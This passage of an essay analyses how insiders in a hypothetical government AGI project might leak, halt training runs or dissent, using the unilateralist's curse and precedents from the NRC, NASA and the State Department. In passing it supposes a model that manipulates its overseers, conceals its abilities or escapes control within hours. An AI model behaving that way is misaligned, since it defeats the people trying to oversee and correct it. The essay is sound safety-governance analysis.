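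Commenters on the LessWrong post argued that a government would prefer to hire people who hadn't taken the pledge, leaving the project with fewer staff who cared about safety. The reply in the thread was that only a handful of people might be able to build AGI, so losing them would slow the project, which was the purpose of the pledge. That tradeoff seems poor if there is only one project, because the people it turned away would have no other frontier laboratory in which to work on safety.

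Careful projects would have leakers too. *Snowdenizing UFAI* answers that an ethical person would expose unsafe projects and leave safer ones alone. But that requires each researcher to judge correctly which kind of project they are in, and someone on a large staff will get it wrong.

Leaders may not need to worry so much. One commenter guessed that some five million Americans with security clearances had produced ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in two decades, which is at most one a year. Most of those people presumably knew nothing worth leaking, so the rate in an AGI project could be much higher. Whatever the rate, leaders always worry, according to another comment in the thread.

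Some precautions don't restrict what staff can read. A project can let everyone read a sensitive file but require two people to copy it, so a mistaken insider needs a colleague who has made the same mistake. With a leak worth −1 and five insiders, the chance that at least two of them favour it is 18 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for at least one. With twenty insiders, the chance that at least two favour it is 85 per cent, so the rule works much better if the project assigns the second person than if the would-be leaker can look for an ally.

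### Leaders who act alone

A project's leaders can also act alone, though all of these arguments cast the dissenter in that role. If a director releases a dangerous model, everybody has to live with the result, even if the staff objected. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher can advance a doubtful new drug, for instance, because later trials exist to catch its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, which he says happens when a technology is new, when a field is poorly regulated, and when there is a small chance of disaster. He says future AI meets all three conditions, and he warns large technology companies against relying on their own first impressions of what they build.

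The same model can describe a release instead of a leak. Suppose releasing an AI system has a value of −1, and five rival developers each decide independently whether to release it. The chance that at least one does is 58 per cent. If the developers merge and only one director decides, the chance drops to 16 per cent.

That advantage of a merger, however, depends on the director being as likely to underrate the system as to overrate it. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project predicts instead that a small group of decision-makers will wrongly believe their AI is aligned. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the model's paper, notes that even one person, if optimistic enough, may be likely to go ahead with something very harmful. If the director's estimates are on average too high by 1, the chance of a release is 50 per cent, and the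 merger has made the world only slightly safer.

Staff could correct much of that error without leaking anything. If the director had to average their own estimate with independent, unbiased estimates from four colleagues and act on the result, the chance of a release would fall from 50 to about 4 per cent. But the director would have to ask for those estimates and accept the average.

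## The case for official channels: formal dissent and the right to halt work

Staff can correct an overconfident director only if the director has to listen to them. Official channels would create that obligation, so nobody would have to leak a document or sabotage a machine to be heard.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the fullest design. Technical staff would have a dissent channel for contesting decisions they thought dangerous, and the authority to pause a training run when there was no time to argue. Both ideas have precedents, some of them decades old, in organisations such as the US nuclear regulator and Toyota.

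### A channel that has to reach a decision

A *reporting* channel for dissent only ensures that leaders hear an objection, while a *resolution* channel obliges the organisation to investigate it and reach a conclusion. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that resolution channels take longer but are much more likely to lead to change. They exist mostly where disputes are technical. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one for an AGI project because the project's most serious disputes would probably be about whether a model was safe to develop.

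The template is the Differing Professional Opinion process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants. The agency created it in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Under the rules of the NRC (2023), a case goes through these steps:

1. The employee raises the matter informally, usually with a supervisor. If that fails, they submit a form explaining which official position they dispute, why, and what might happen if the agency keeps to it.
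2. A programme manager checks that the case is eligible and helps to set up a panel. It normally has three members, including one from a list that the employee can supply. None of them should have authority over the employee or, if possible, have worked on the disputed decision.
3. The panel agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee, then reads records, interviews people and writes a report.
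4. A senior official reads the report and issues a decision with reasons.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's head of operations or, in some cases, to its commissioners.

Employees who want to hide their identity can use a *surrogate*, a manager who submits the objection for them and relays messages to and from the panel. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks surrogates could be extremely useful in an AGI project, because fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using dissent channels. The panel members would ideally come from the project's internal audit team. That seems sensible in a compartmentalised project, where the only other people who understood a team's work might be those who approved it.

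A good panel would greatly weaken the unilateralist's curse. In the model from Bostrom and colleagues, if granting an objection would have a value of −1 because the work is in fact safe, at least one of twenty insiders with independent errors will almost certainly object. But if three panel members judge the case independently and decide by majority, they will uphold the objection only 7 per cent of the time. If granting it would have a value of +1, they will uphold it 93 per cent of the time.

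This assumes that panel members are as likely to overrate a danger as to underrate it. If they have absorbed the leaders' confidence and undervalue granting an objection by 1 on average, they will uphold the correct objection only half the time. Letting the dissenter nominate a member should help a little.

The NRC's own process is weaker than this calculation suggests, because its panels only advise the official who decides the case, although Hastings-Woodhouse writes of appealing against the panel's decision. That official is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. In an AGI project, the head of model training might similarly decide whether a training run was reckless.

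According to POGO, the Department of Energy has a similar process with a better rule, which requires a decision-maker to get a more senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations. An AGI project could send such disagreements to the Board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a group of technical experts whom Congress would empower to approve or forbid major steps.

The Department of Energy also lets contractors appeal to its headquarters, whereas the NRC lets them file an objection but not appeal. The difference could matter a great deal in an AGI project, because a government that took control through defence contracts might employ few of the engineers directly.

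Surrogates may also protect people less than Hastings-Woodhouse hopes. The NRC's form asks whom the employee has already talked to about the disagreement, so a supervisor might easily recognise the argument when somebody else raised it. The NRC promises only reasonable efforts to keep the employee's name secret.

### The right to stop a training run

A panel might take months to report, and by then a developer could have finished training the disputed model and started using it. NASA usually deals with this problem by putting the contested decision on hold. Managers can go ahead anyway, but they must formally accept responsibility for the risk.

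Hastings-Woodhouse's pause authority works faster and is harder to override. Any member of a technical team, however junior, who suspected extreme and imminent danger could have the run halted at once. They would need to reach only a designated point of contact, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff might take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

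The halt would need more senior support the longer it lasted. Within an hour, the person who called it might have to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the Board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The Board would decide any dispute left unsettled at lower levels.

The amount of working time lost to false alarms depends mostly on how long each review takes. Suppose that 500 staff have pause authority, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false halt in a given month is then 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent, and on average there will be one every two months. The project would lose an average of six hours a year if each review took an hour, and six weeks a year if each took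 a week.

The rate of 0.1 per cent is an assumption, but it may be roughly right. It comes to 12 alarms a year per thousand staff. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees, and from 2010 to 2018 it received about 18 formal objections a year through its two dissent processes, or six per thousand staff. Some of those objections were presumably correct, but halting a run would take less effort than writing a formal objection, so people might do it more readily.

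A larger staff would produce more false halts, about five a month with 5,000 people. Most projects could tolerate that if each halt lasted an hour, but if each lasted a week, the model would hardly ever be training.

The hour is therefore the part of the design most worth protecting, and Hastings-Woodhouse's other recommendations could undermine it. They include having technical teams present the Board with a safety case before training resumes, and the Board might also require a supermajority to restart it. These conditions are reasonable after a serious alarm, but if they applied to every misread graph, an hour's interruption could easily become a week's.

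There is some evidence that an urgent message can reach top leaders within an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to warn the President of imminent threats. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the compliance team would also have to judge the warnings, which is harder than delivering them.

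Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that someone who wanted to delay the project could keep halting runs and claim to be concerned about safety. Staff could instead make *pause requests*, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review within a short period while the run continued. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly a model could escape control. Hastings-Woodhouse does not rule out that an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, but considers this speculative. The most cautious policy would therefore let everyone pause runs immediately and accept some risk of sabotage. Requiring senior approval after an hour should reduce that risk.

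If reviews really take an hour, requests would save very little time. In the example with 500 staff, they would prevent at most half an hour of false halts a month. A saboteur who stopped the run for an hour every day would waste about 4 per cent of the project's training time, but everybody involved would know who was doing it. The project could then take away that person's pause authority, though it would want the Board to approve this, because a director could use the same power against an engineer who kept finding real faults. Requests look much more useful if reviews take days.

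### Factories, building sites and cockpits

Other industries already let junior people interrupt work. At Toyota, anyone on the production line who suspects a threat to a vehicle's quality or safety can pull a cable that stops production. Many construction and manufacturing firms have *stop-work authority* programmes that let employees refuse to continue in hazardous conditions without fear of retaliation. Airlines train junior crew members to be assertive with their captains as part of Crew Resource Management, a method developed after several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

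Hastings-Woodhouse calls such practices common and effective, but gives no figures for how often people use them or how many accidents they prevent. The evidence on aviation indicates that communication failures, particularly from junior to senior staff, often cause accidents, but it doesn't show how well assertiveness training prevents those failures.

These precedents also differ from a halt to AGI training. Stop-work authority typically covers hazards to the workers themselves. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a similar right would let an AI contractor refuse their own duties but not stop the whole project.

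Toyota's cable is a closer match, since it stops everybody's work, but car workers can usually point to the fault. A supervisor can look at a badly fitted door and agree or disagree on the spot, and the worker learns from the answer. An engineer who thinks a model is concealing its abilities may have only an ambiguous test result to show, and may never find out whether the alarm was justified. Engineers in that position are likely to raise more false alarms than car workers do, and to stay silent about more real problems.

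Staff may also hesitate to use an authority that nobody has used before. Assertiveness training for crew members suggests that a formal right to speak isn't enough when they have to challenge a captain. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests emergency drills, modelled on exercises in which the State Department tries to deliver simulated CRITIC warnings in under ten minutes. A project could include practice halts in those drills to get junior staff used to stopping a run and to check whether the point of contact answers the phone.

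### How often people use dissent channels

There is much better evidence on dissent channels than on pause authority, and it is mostly discouraging. The table gives POGO's figures for several of these channels, except that the 59 days comes from Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| Channel | What it does | Use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department: Dissent Channel | Reports disagreement with foreign policy | 5 to 10 times a year on average | Usually up to 60 days for a reply |
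| NRC: Differing Professional Opinion | Resolves disputes over settled positions | About 3 times a year, 2010–2018 | Mostly 200 to 300 days, 2005–2013 |
| NRC: Non-Concurrence Process | Resolves disputes over draft decisions | Almost 15 times a year, 2010–2018 | 59 business days |
| NASA: Dissenting Opinion Process | Resolves disputes of almost any kind | NASA keeps no central count | 4 to 7 months in two cases |
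| NASA: Safety Reporting System | Investigates anonymous safety reports | Almost 25 times a year, 1987–2020 | 9 to 18 months if not critical |

The State Department's dissent channel is the oldest and has rarely been busy. It received the most messages in 1977, when there were 33, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). By the 1980s it was receiving about five a year, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes officers who said they were afraid to use it. Only a handful of messages have affected policy, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017).

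The experience of Joseph Cassidy, a veteran diplomat, seems fairly typical. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, he used the channel to challenge the American embassy's political strategy there. He heard that the National Security Council had discussed his memo, but policy did not change and he doesn't remember getting a formal reply. Much later, policy staff told him informally that the memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

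The NRC's process achieves more. Dissents there quite often lead the agency to change or clarify a policy. In 2019 an employee objected to how the agency was handling a reactor fuel issue, lost, and appealed. The head of operations then credited the employee with several important changes that would protect public health and safety. Without the right of appeal, the case would presumably have ended with the first rejection.

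Low use needn't mean a channel has failed. The NRC (2014) says informal conversations settle the vast majority of disagreements. When a reporter asked about the declining use of the State Department's channel, a senior official replied that it might be a sign of success. A formal channel might even encourage informal dissent. Donald Steinberg, who helped create one at the US Agency for International Development in 2011, remembers only one person using it while he was there, but after the agency announced it, more people brought their concerns straight to his office.

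Only 15 per cent of NRC staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*. Fear of retaliation probably explains only part of this reluctance, since just 20 per cent of staff in a 2015 survey did not believe they could raise concerns without such fear. Others may have expected the process to achieve nothing, or preferred to talk to a manager.

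The NRC has recently tried to speed up the process. In March 2026 it cut its target for resolving a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Two trials of the equivalent change to the Non-Concurrence Process took an average of 7.5 business days, according to Nuclear News. The agency now ranks each case by its importance to safety, declines to reconsider issues it has already settled, and frees the staff who handle a case from their other work.

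An AGI project could copy that last measure at little risk. Ranking cases is riskier, because managers may be tempted to classify an awkward objection as minor. The NRC made these changes under political pressure to license reactors faster, and two trials aren't much evidence that reviews will stay thorough. In a 2018 survey, most dissenters cared more about how effective the process was than how quick it was.

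Even the new target of eleven business days, just over two weeks, is far too slow for deciding whether a halted training run should resume. If the 500-person project stopped the run for that long after every false alarm, it would lose more than a week a month. The compliance team would have to make a rough judgement within hours and leave the panel to settle any deeper disagreement about whether the project was training its models safely.

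### What happens to the people who use them

Most agencies formally ban retaliation, but people who use dissent channels often report it. In a 2016 survey of NRC staff who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion, every respondent described some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings or a change in responsibilities. In 2013, 75 per cent of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating. Utility Dive reports that some staff in a leaked NRC study also said they had missed promotions.

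These groups were small, and POGO points out that the surveys measure what people believed happened to them. Some may have blamed the process for a setback they would have suffered anyway. But the belief is long-standing. In 2000 the NRC's inspector general reported, in *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, that staff strongly believed filing a dissent would harm their careers. An engineer who believes this may stay silent whether or not it is true.

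Investigators have confirmed a few cases of retaliation at the State Department. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, sent dissent messages criticising the Australian government. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against him and that he had been forced into retirement. The ambassador faced no penalty and stayed in post another three years. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the dissent channel to oppose one of her decisions. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. The most recent formal allegations that POGO could find were from 2014 and 2015, and the department's inspector general did not substantiate them.

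Subtler penalties are harder to prove. American diplomats must be promoted within a set time or leave, and promotion depends partly on reputation. A former diplomat called the Dissent Channel a "nuclear option", and an NRC manager complained in 2017 that senior executives there had described Differing Professional Opinions as nuclear bombs. Cassidy advised a colleague not to use the Dissent Channel unless this was the most important issue of her career, but an AGI project would need its safety engineers to object more than once in a career.

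Anonymity would help more than another ban on retaliation. Staff who use NASA's Safety Reporting System mail their reports to an outside contractor, which removes identifying details before NASA sees them. An investigator who accidentally works out who wrote a report has to leave the case. People use this system more than any other in the table that has a count, although NASA is also much larger than the NRC. The drawback is that nobody can easily ask an anonymous author what they meant, a problem that a surrogate tries to solve.

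A project could also reward dissent. NASA's Engineering and Technology Directorate gives its highest award, which includes money, to people who dissent to protect engineering integrity. Jonathan Finer, a former State Department chief of staff, told POGO that only promotions and appointments would really change a culture in which people are reluctant to dissent. If he is right, the project's engineers will watch whether the first person who halts a training run by mistake still gets promoted.

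Complaints of retaliation also need an investigator who is hard to dismiss. In most agencies the inspector general investigates them, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a specially appointed one could run the AGI project's internal audit. But President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. The audit team would also supply the dissent panels, so a President determined to build AGI quickly could weaken both safeguards by replacing a few people. It is also untested whether federal whistleblower law protects people who use a dissent channel.

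### When an official objection leaks

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, after some of its staff signed a statement opposing the American bombing of Cambodia. According to AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, the department intended the channel to keep dissent out of the press. In an old edition of its *Foreign Affairs Manual*, the department threatened to discipline anyone who revealed a dissent message or its author to unauthorised people.

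That has not always worked. In 2016, 51 people signed a message about Syria, which leaked to the press. Early the next year, about a thousand signed one against President Trump's ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* describes it as by far the biggest in the channel's history. That message also leaked, and the White House press secretary said the dissenters should "either get with the program or they can go".

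A message with a thousand signatures illustrates the unilateralist's curse. If each signatory had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it to a reporter, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would. A project could limit the number of people who sign an objection, but leaders may find a large group harder to ignore. The project might do better to separate the objection from the technical evidence. Hundreds of engineers could then sign a statement that a model was unsafe, while only the panel read the test results that might help a rival.

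Leaders who overrule an objection may also want to keep it from the officials who supervise them. In 1975 a House committee demanded a dissent memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticised American policy leading up to the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead. Boyatt said the State Department had cut up his memo and mixed it with other text to disguise it. It took more than 30 years and a lawsuit to get the original published.

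The NRC is more open. Employees can ask the agency to publish their case once it has closed, with or without their names, though managers decide what to release. In September 2026, the senior minority-party members of two congressional subcommittees wrote to the NRC to ask for every formal staff dissent about its current reforms (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). An official objection can therefore be useful even after managers reject it, if somebody outside knows to ask for it. Few members of Congress might know enough about a secret AGI project to ask, but the project could automatically send every closed case to a committee with security clearance.

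Some people will lose their case and still be certain they are right. An NRC employee in that position must carry out the assigned work, but may take a safety concern to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. Boyatt chose not to give his memorandum to Congress or the press, and wrote after he retired that the decision had haunted him. An AGI engineer who had lost an appeal might face the same choice, knowing that a panel of informed colleagues had heard the whole argument and rejected it.

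## When a lone insider should defer to colleagues

Most insiders who are thinking of leaking a document or halting a run know much less about what their colleagues think of their argument than an engineer who has lost an appeal to a panel of colleagues. Other people have probably seen the same evidence, and nobody has acted. People who want to rely on insiders and people who fear them disagree about how much weight to give that inaction.

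The principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues propose as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, is a partial answer. It applies to people who are acting for the common good and can each take or prevent an action regardless of what the others want. They should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group would be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. The principle therefore permits some leaks, and how many depends on the situation.

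### Three ways to conform

The simplest way is for insiders to share their evidence and reasoning. An engineer with an alarming test result may then learn that another team has already fixed the fault. But talking takes time, and insiders may not know who else has seen the evidence. Sometimes telling people is itself the act in dispute, because in a compartmentalised project, describing the test to a colleague without the right clearance is already a leak. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

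The second way, which needs no conversation, is for the insider to lower their own estimate of the leak's value, as sensible bidders do at an auction. Those bidders know that the winner tends to overpay, so they offer a little less than they think the item is worth. An insider's decision to leak matters only if nobody else leaks, and in that case they probably think more highly of the idea than anyone else does. They should ask what the leak is likely to be worth given that everyone else rates it lower. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this properly, since people can seldom put a number on the value of a real decision.

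The third way is to let a group procedure decide. Insiders can go on believing that their colleagues are wrong, as long as they don't act on it, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly procedure would work to some extent. If only the tallest person with access to a document may leak it, then a single estimate counts, and the group no longer leaks too often merely because it is large. The paper also suggests some norms that people might actually accept:

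- Follow existing laws and institutions, if the curse would disappear once everybody followed them.
- Call a majority vote among the people who could act, and accept the result.
- If a vote is impossible, act only if you think a majority would have voted for it.

Scientists have created a procedure before when none existed. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. They kept to this until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

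In an AGI project, the first norm would usually mean using the dissent channel. The imagined vote is for insiders who have no channel, or who can't reveal what they know to the people running it. Wishful thinking can distort it, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues think it would still help somewhat, provided the people keenest to act realise they are unusually keen.

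The result of a vote, real or imagined, also depends on who takes part. Limiting it to people who could carry out the act leaves out anyone who gave up that ability because they thought it was a bad idea. In an AGI project, this would exclude safety researchers who resigned or refused to join. Such a limit also leaves out everyone else the act would affect. Most colleagues of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against him, while many outsiders might have voted for him.

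Outsiders can't vote on a secret they haven't heard, so an insider would have to imagine how they would vote if they knew it. This is reasonable in principle, but an engineer who is free to imagine the public's vote will probably conclude that the public agrees with them.

### How high to set the bar

The second way of conforming can be put into numbers. When twenty insiders in the model each leak on any estimate above zero, a leak worth −1 happens 97 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a lone insider. To bring twenty people back to 16 per cent, the calculation goes as follows:

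1. All twenty must stay silent 84 per cent of the time, so each must stay silent 99.14 per cent of the time, because 0.9914 to the power of 20 is 0.84.
2. A standard normal error is below 2.38 with a probability of 99.14 per cent.
3. The leak is worth −1, so each person should act only on an estimate above 2.38 − 1, or 1.38.

When twenty people know the information, this caution almost never prevents a good leak. Each of them would estimate the value of a leak worth +1 at more than 1.38 only 35 per cent of the time, but the chance that none of the twenty would is less than 1 in 5,000. If only two people know and both use the same threshold, the good leak happens just 58 per cent of the time.

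| People who know | Bar that holds a −1 leak to 16% | Chance of a +1 leak with that bar | Chance of a +1 leak with a bar of 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 93% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 99% | 88% |
| 20 | 1.38 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues instead choose the bar that gives the best average result when the values of the possible acts themselves vary, following a standard normal distribution. Their bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, which is a little stricter for small groups but rises with group size in much the same way.

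Both calculations assume that people make independent mistakes. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, twenty people with a bar of 1.38 will make the +1 leak 88 per cent of the time and the −1 leak 9 per cent. If they all make the same error, the figures fall to 35 and 1 per cent. In that case they should use a lone insider's bar of zero. So the right bar depends on how many people know and how independent their judgments are.

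An insider in a secret project may not know either of these things. If twenty people each believe that only one other person has seen the document, and each leaks it if they estimate the leak's value at more than 0.39, a leak whose true value is −1 happens 82 per cent of the time. If two people each think they are among twenty, a good leak often fails to happen. Compartmentalisation makes both mistakes more likely. Bostrom and colleagues say in their 2013 working paper that their equations can allow for an uncertain number of people and for shared information, but that this makes them far more complex.

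### What rational colleagues would do

Perhaps insiders would make some of this correction without being told to. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the original mathematics but disputes the common description of it as a trap for any group of altruists who can act alone. The post argues that the problem affects only people who follow their own impressions without considering what the others' inaction implies.

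Suppose that fifteen scientists can each publish the same discovery, which is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and that each has an independent impression of it that is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them thinks it would be helpful. Her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and if they are following their own impressions, their silence means they all think it harmful. In that case, the odds that she is right are about 1 in 1.6 million, so she should stay silent too, even though none of the others has told her anything.

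But the others can reason in the same way. If they would all stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence and might as well trust her own impression and publish. The others could each reach the same conclusion. They can escape this loop by choosing at random whether to publish. If each scientist who thinks the discovery is helpful publishes it with a probability of about 15 per cent, nobody can improve the expected result by changing only their own behaviour.

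This is better than following impressions, but the scientists would still often be wrong. The post's formulas imply that fifteen rational scientists acting separately would publish a harmful discovery 43 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent, and suppress a helpful one 18 per cent of the time. Their average error rate would be 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single scientist chosen by lot and less than 2 per cent for a majority vote.

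Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people who can't communicate all adopt the best strategy they could share, none of them can do better by deviating from it. He adds that they could plausibly do better still if somebody gave them different roles, as choosing one scientist by lot does. A project can assign roles in advance, for instance by naming the person on each team who decides whether to take a concern further, but this would work badly if the director chose those people.

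Real insiders may not reason so carefully. The LessWrong post cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which mock jurors took some account of when their vote would be decisive, and a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), in which firms bid very rationally. But firms bid repeatedly, employ specialists, and lose money when they bid badly. An engineer will probably decide whether to leak AGI secrets at most once, without being able to ask anyone for advice.

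### When colleagues stay silent for other reasons

All of these corrections treat a colleague's silence as a sign that the colleague sees no good reason to act. Silence is a much weaker sign if people who do see a reason tend to keep quiet anyway.

The example of the fifteen scientists can be adapted to show how much weaker silence is as evidence when worried colleagues might not speak up. Suppose fifteen engineers have seen a test result that is equally likely to indicate a real danger or a false one, and each judges it correctly 75 per cent of the time. One is worried and the other fourteen say nothing. If every worried engineer would have spoken up, the chance that the danger is real is again about 1 in 1.6 million. If only half would have, it is still below 3 per cent. But if only 15 per cent would have, the share of NRC staff who said they were willing to raise a safety concern through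 a Differing Professional Opinion, the chance is 49 per cent.

The lone engineer therefore shouldn't ignore colleagues just because some of them are afraid to speak up. The engineer should give their own opinion much more weight only if most of the worried colleagues are keeping quiet, at least in a group of this size whose members judge independently.

Fear is common among people who do eventually speak. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each discouraged between 40 and 80 per cent of them. The fear was often justified, since 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. But the cases come from lists of famous whistleblowers, all of whom succeeded in passing on their information, so we can't use them to estimate the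 number a lone insider needs, which is how many others saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet.

Shared incentives are harder to allow for, because people may not notice how the incentives influence them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may censor themselves if they all benefit when the company releases a model or becomes more valuable. They may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Colleagues with the same shares and contract have the same reasons to keep quiet, so twenty silent people may provide little more evidence than one.

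Hiring can have the same effect even when nobody hides their opinion. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical plan with a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that risk vary, and the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough for them to accept the plan. Every employee then sincerely believes the plan is fine, so an insider who consults them will hear the same mistake from each one.

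A commenter on the post who writes as an OpenAI employee calls selective hiring "very real". The commenter says that many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join the company, and that some who do join leave because of the stress. The commenter doubts that compartmentalisation explains much yet, and says that people don't really get fired merely for caring about the risk. This is one employee's impression of one company, but if it is right, the absence of alarm inside OpenAI partly reflects who works there.

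Another commenter points out that employees may see a danger and still have a respectable reason to carry on, such as believing that their company is more careful than whoever would replace it. Outsiders would therefore be wrong to take their silence as a sign that the work is safe. This reason would be weaker in a single project with no domestic rivals, though staff could still believe that their project was more careful than a Chinese one.

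Ignorance is the easiest of the three to deal with. An insider should count only the colleagues who have seen the evidence and could understand it, which in a compartmentalised project might be four people out of four thousand. The others' silence is not evidence. But ignorance can also be a reason to defer, because the four may not know what another team has found. An insider who can't tell which side is missing something has good reason to ask questions first, if the project allows it.

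Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would worsen a group's existing bias against acting alone. A project could reduce this problem by finding out what its staff think. *Third-party compliance reviews* recommends anonymous surveys as a way for employees to share concerns. If such a survey found that forty of fifty informed engineers thought a run unsafe, each of the forty would learn that most of their colleagues agreed with them. If it found only one, that person would have much better grounds for deferring than if their colleagues had simply said nothing.

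### Halts, warnings and sabotage

The unilateralist's curse also applies to halts and vetoes, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "formally equivalent" to the original problem, "with merely the sign reversed". They note that countries casting a veto in the UN Security Council often claim to serve the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

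The correction is also reversed, so an engineer who wants to halt a training run should consider that they may be the most pessimistic person in the group. If twenty engineers each halt the run only when they estimate its value at below −1.38, they stop a run worth +1 in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent if each halts it at any estimate below zero.

But even among acts described by the same mathematics, how cautious an insider should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether somebody else can correct it.

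| Act | Cost of a mistake | Who decides next | Case for deferring to colleagues first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open halt with a prompt review | Some hours of training time | The compliance team, then the Board | Weak |
| Report to an authority with clearance | Officials' time and some goodwill | The authority | Weak |
| Public warning without secrets | Needless alarm | The public and its representatives | Moderate |
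| Leak of technical documents | Lasting help to rivals | Anyone who reads them | Strong |
| Hidden sabotage | Unknown until somebody finds it | Nobody | Very strong |

An insider hardly needs to defer to colleagues before calling a halt that will be reviewed. Even if the twenty engineers ignore the correction, a panel of three independent reviewers would wrongly confirm a needless halt only 7 per cent of the time. Asking the engineers to hold back as well would save some training time, but pause authority exists to catch the danger that only one of them has noticed.

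Armstrong's 2016 response to the paper supports this. He argues that society often benefits from people who overrate their own ideas. Most entrepreneurs are probably wrong about their product, but it is still good that they try, because customers decide which products survive. Courts and politics also work by setting one-sided people against each other. An engineer who calls for a review can be one-sided too, since someone else will hear the other side.

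Halting a run for review helps only if the reviewers are good. Armstrong gives the example of experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous. When challenged by critics, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers who largely shared their priorities, which are tools for managing ordinary research problems. An AGI project's compliance team might resemble those reviewers. If it would approve any run, the halt achieves nothing, and the engineer must again choose between staying silent and leaking.

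He expects the curse to be worse for rare disasters partly because there is little data, so people's theories lead them to very different conclusions. In the model, that means larger errors. If the standard deviation of each estimate were 2 instead of 1, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one of twenty people with a bar of 1.38 would make a leak worth −1. They would need a bar of nearly 3.8 to bring this down to 16 per cent. The dangers of AGI are probably at least that hard to estimate. An insider with an unusual theory of how a model might kill everyone should be more willing than usual to ask for a halt, but less willing to publish a technical document.

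Waiting normally has some value, because an insider can usually leak later but can't undo a leak. That stops being true if the model might escape tomorrow. Halting the run leaves the insider free to leak later or not at all, which is another reason to prefer it if the project grants pause authority.

Sabotage fits the model worst. A second person publishing the same leaked document makes little difference, but two people who secretly alter the same AI model may do twice the damage, or damage it in ways neither expected. If twenty engineers each sabotaged the run whenever they thought it would do good, about three on average would sabotage a run that the project ought to continue. They couldn't discover one another by watching for a reaction, because hidden sabotage is meant not to cause one.

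### Whether the decision is the insider's to make

So far the only reason to defer has been that the colleagues may be right. A second reason is that an insider may not be entitled to decide for everyone else, even when the insider is right. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) explains why this matters for state secrets, and why it sometimes doesn't settle whether to defer.

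She writes about the illegal disclosure of classified information to the public. She considers whether it is wrong because it breaks a promise, betrays the country or does harm, and finds none of these explanations sufficient. For example, a promise to conceal a crime has little binding force, and patriots sometimes break the law. In her view, the problem is that such disclosure is "political vigilantism", in which the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses its power. In a democracy, citizens have collectively decided who holds which powers, and everyone has a moral duty to respect that arrangement. Under a tyranny, the duty is weak or absent.

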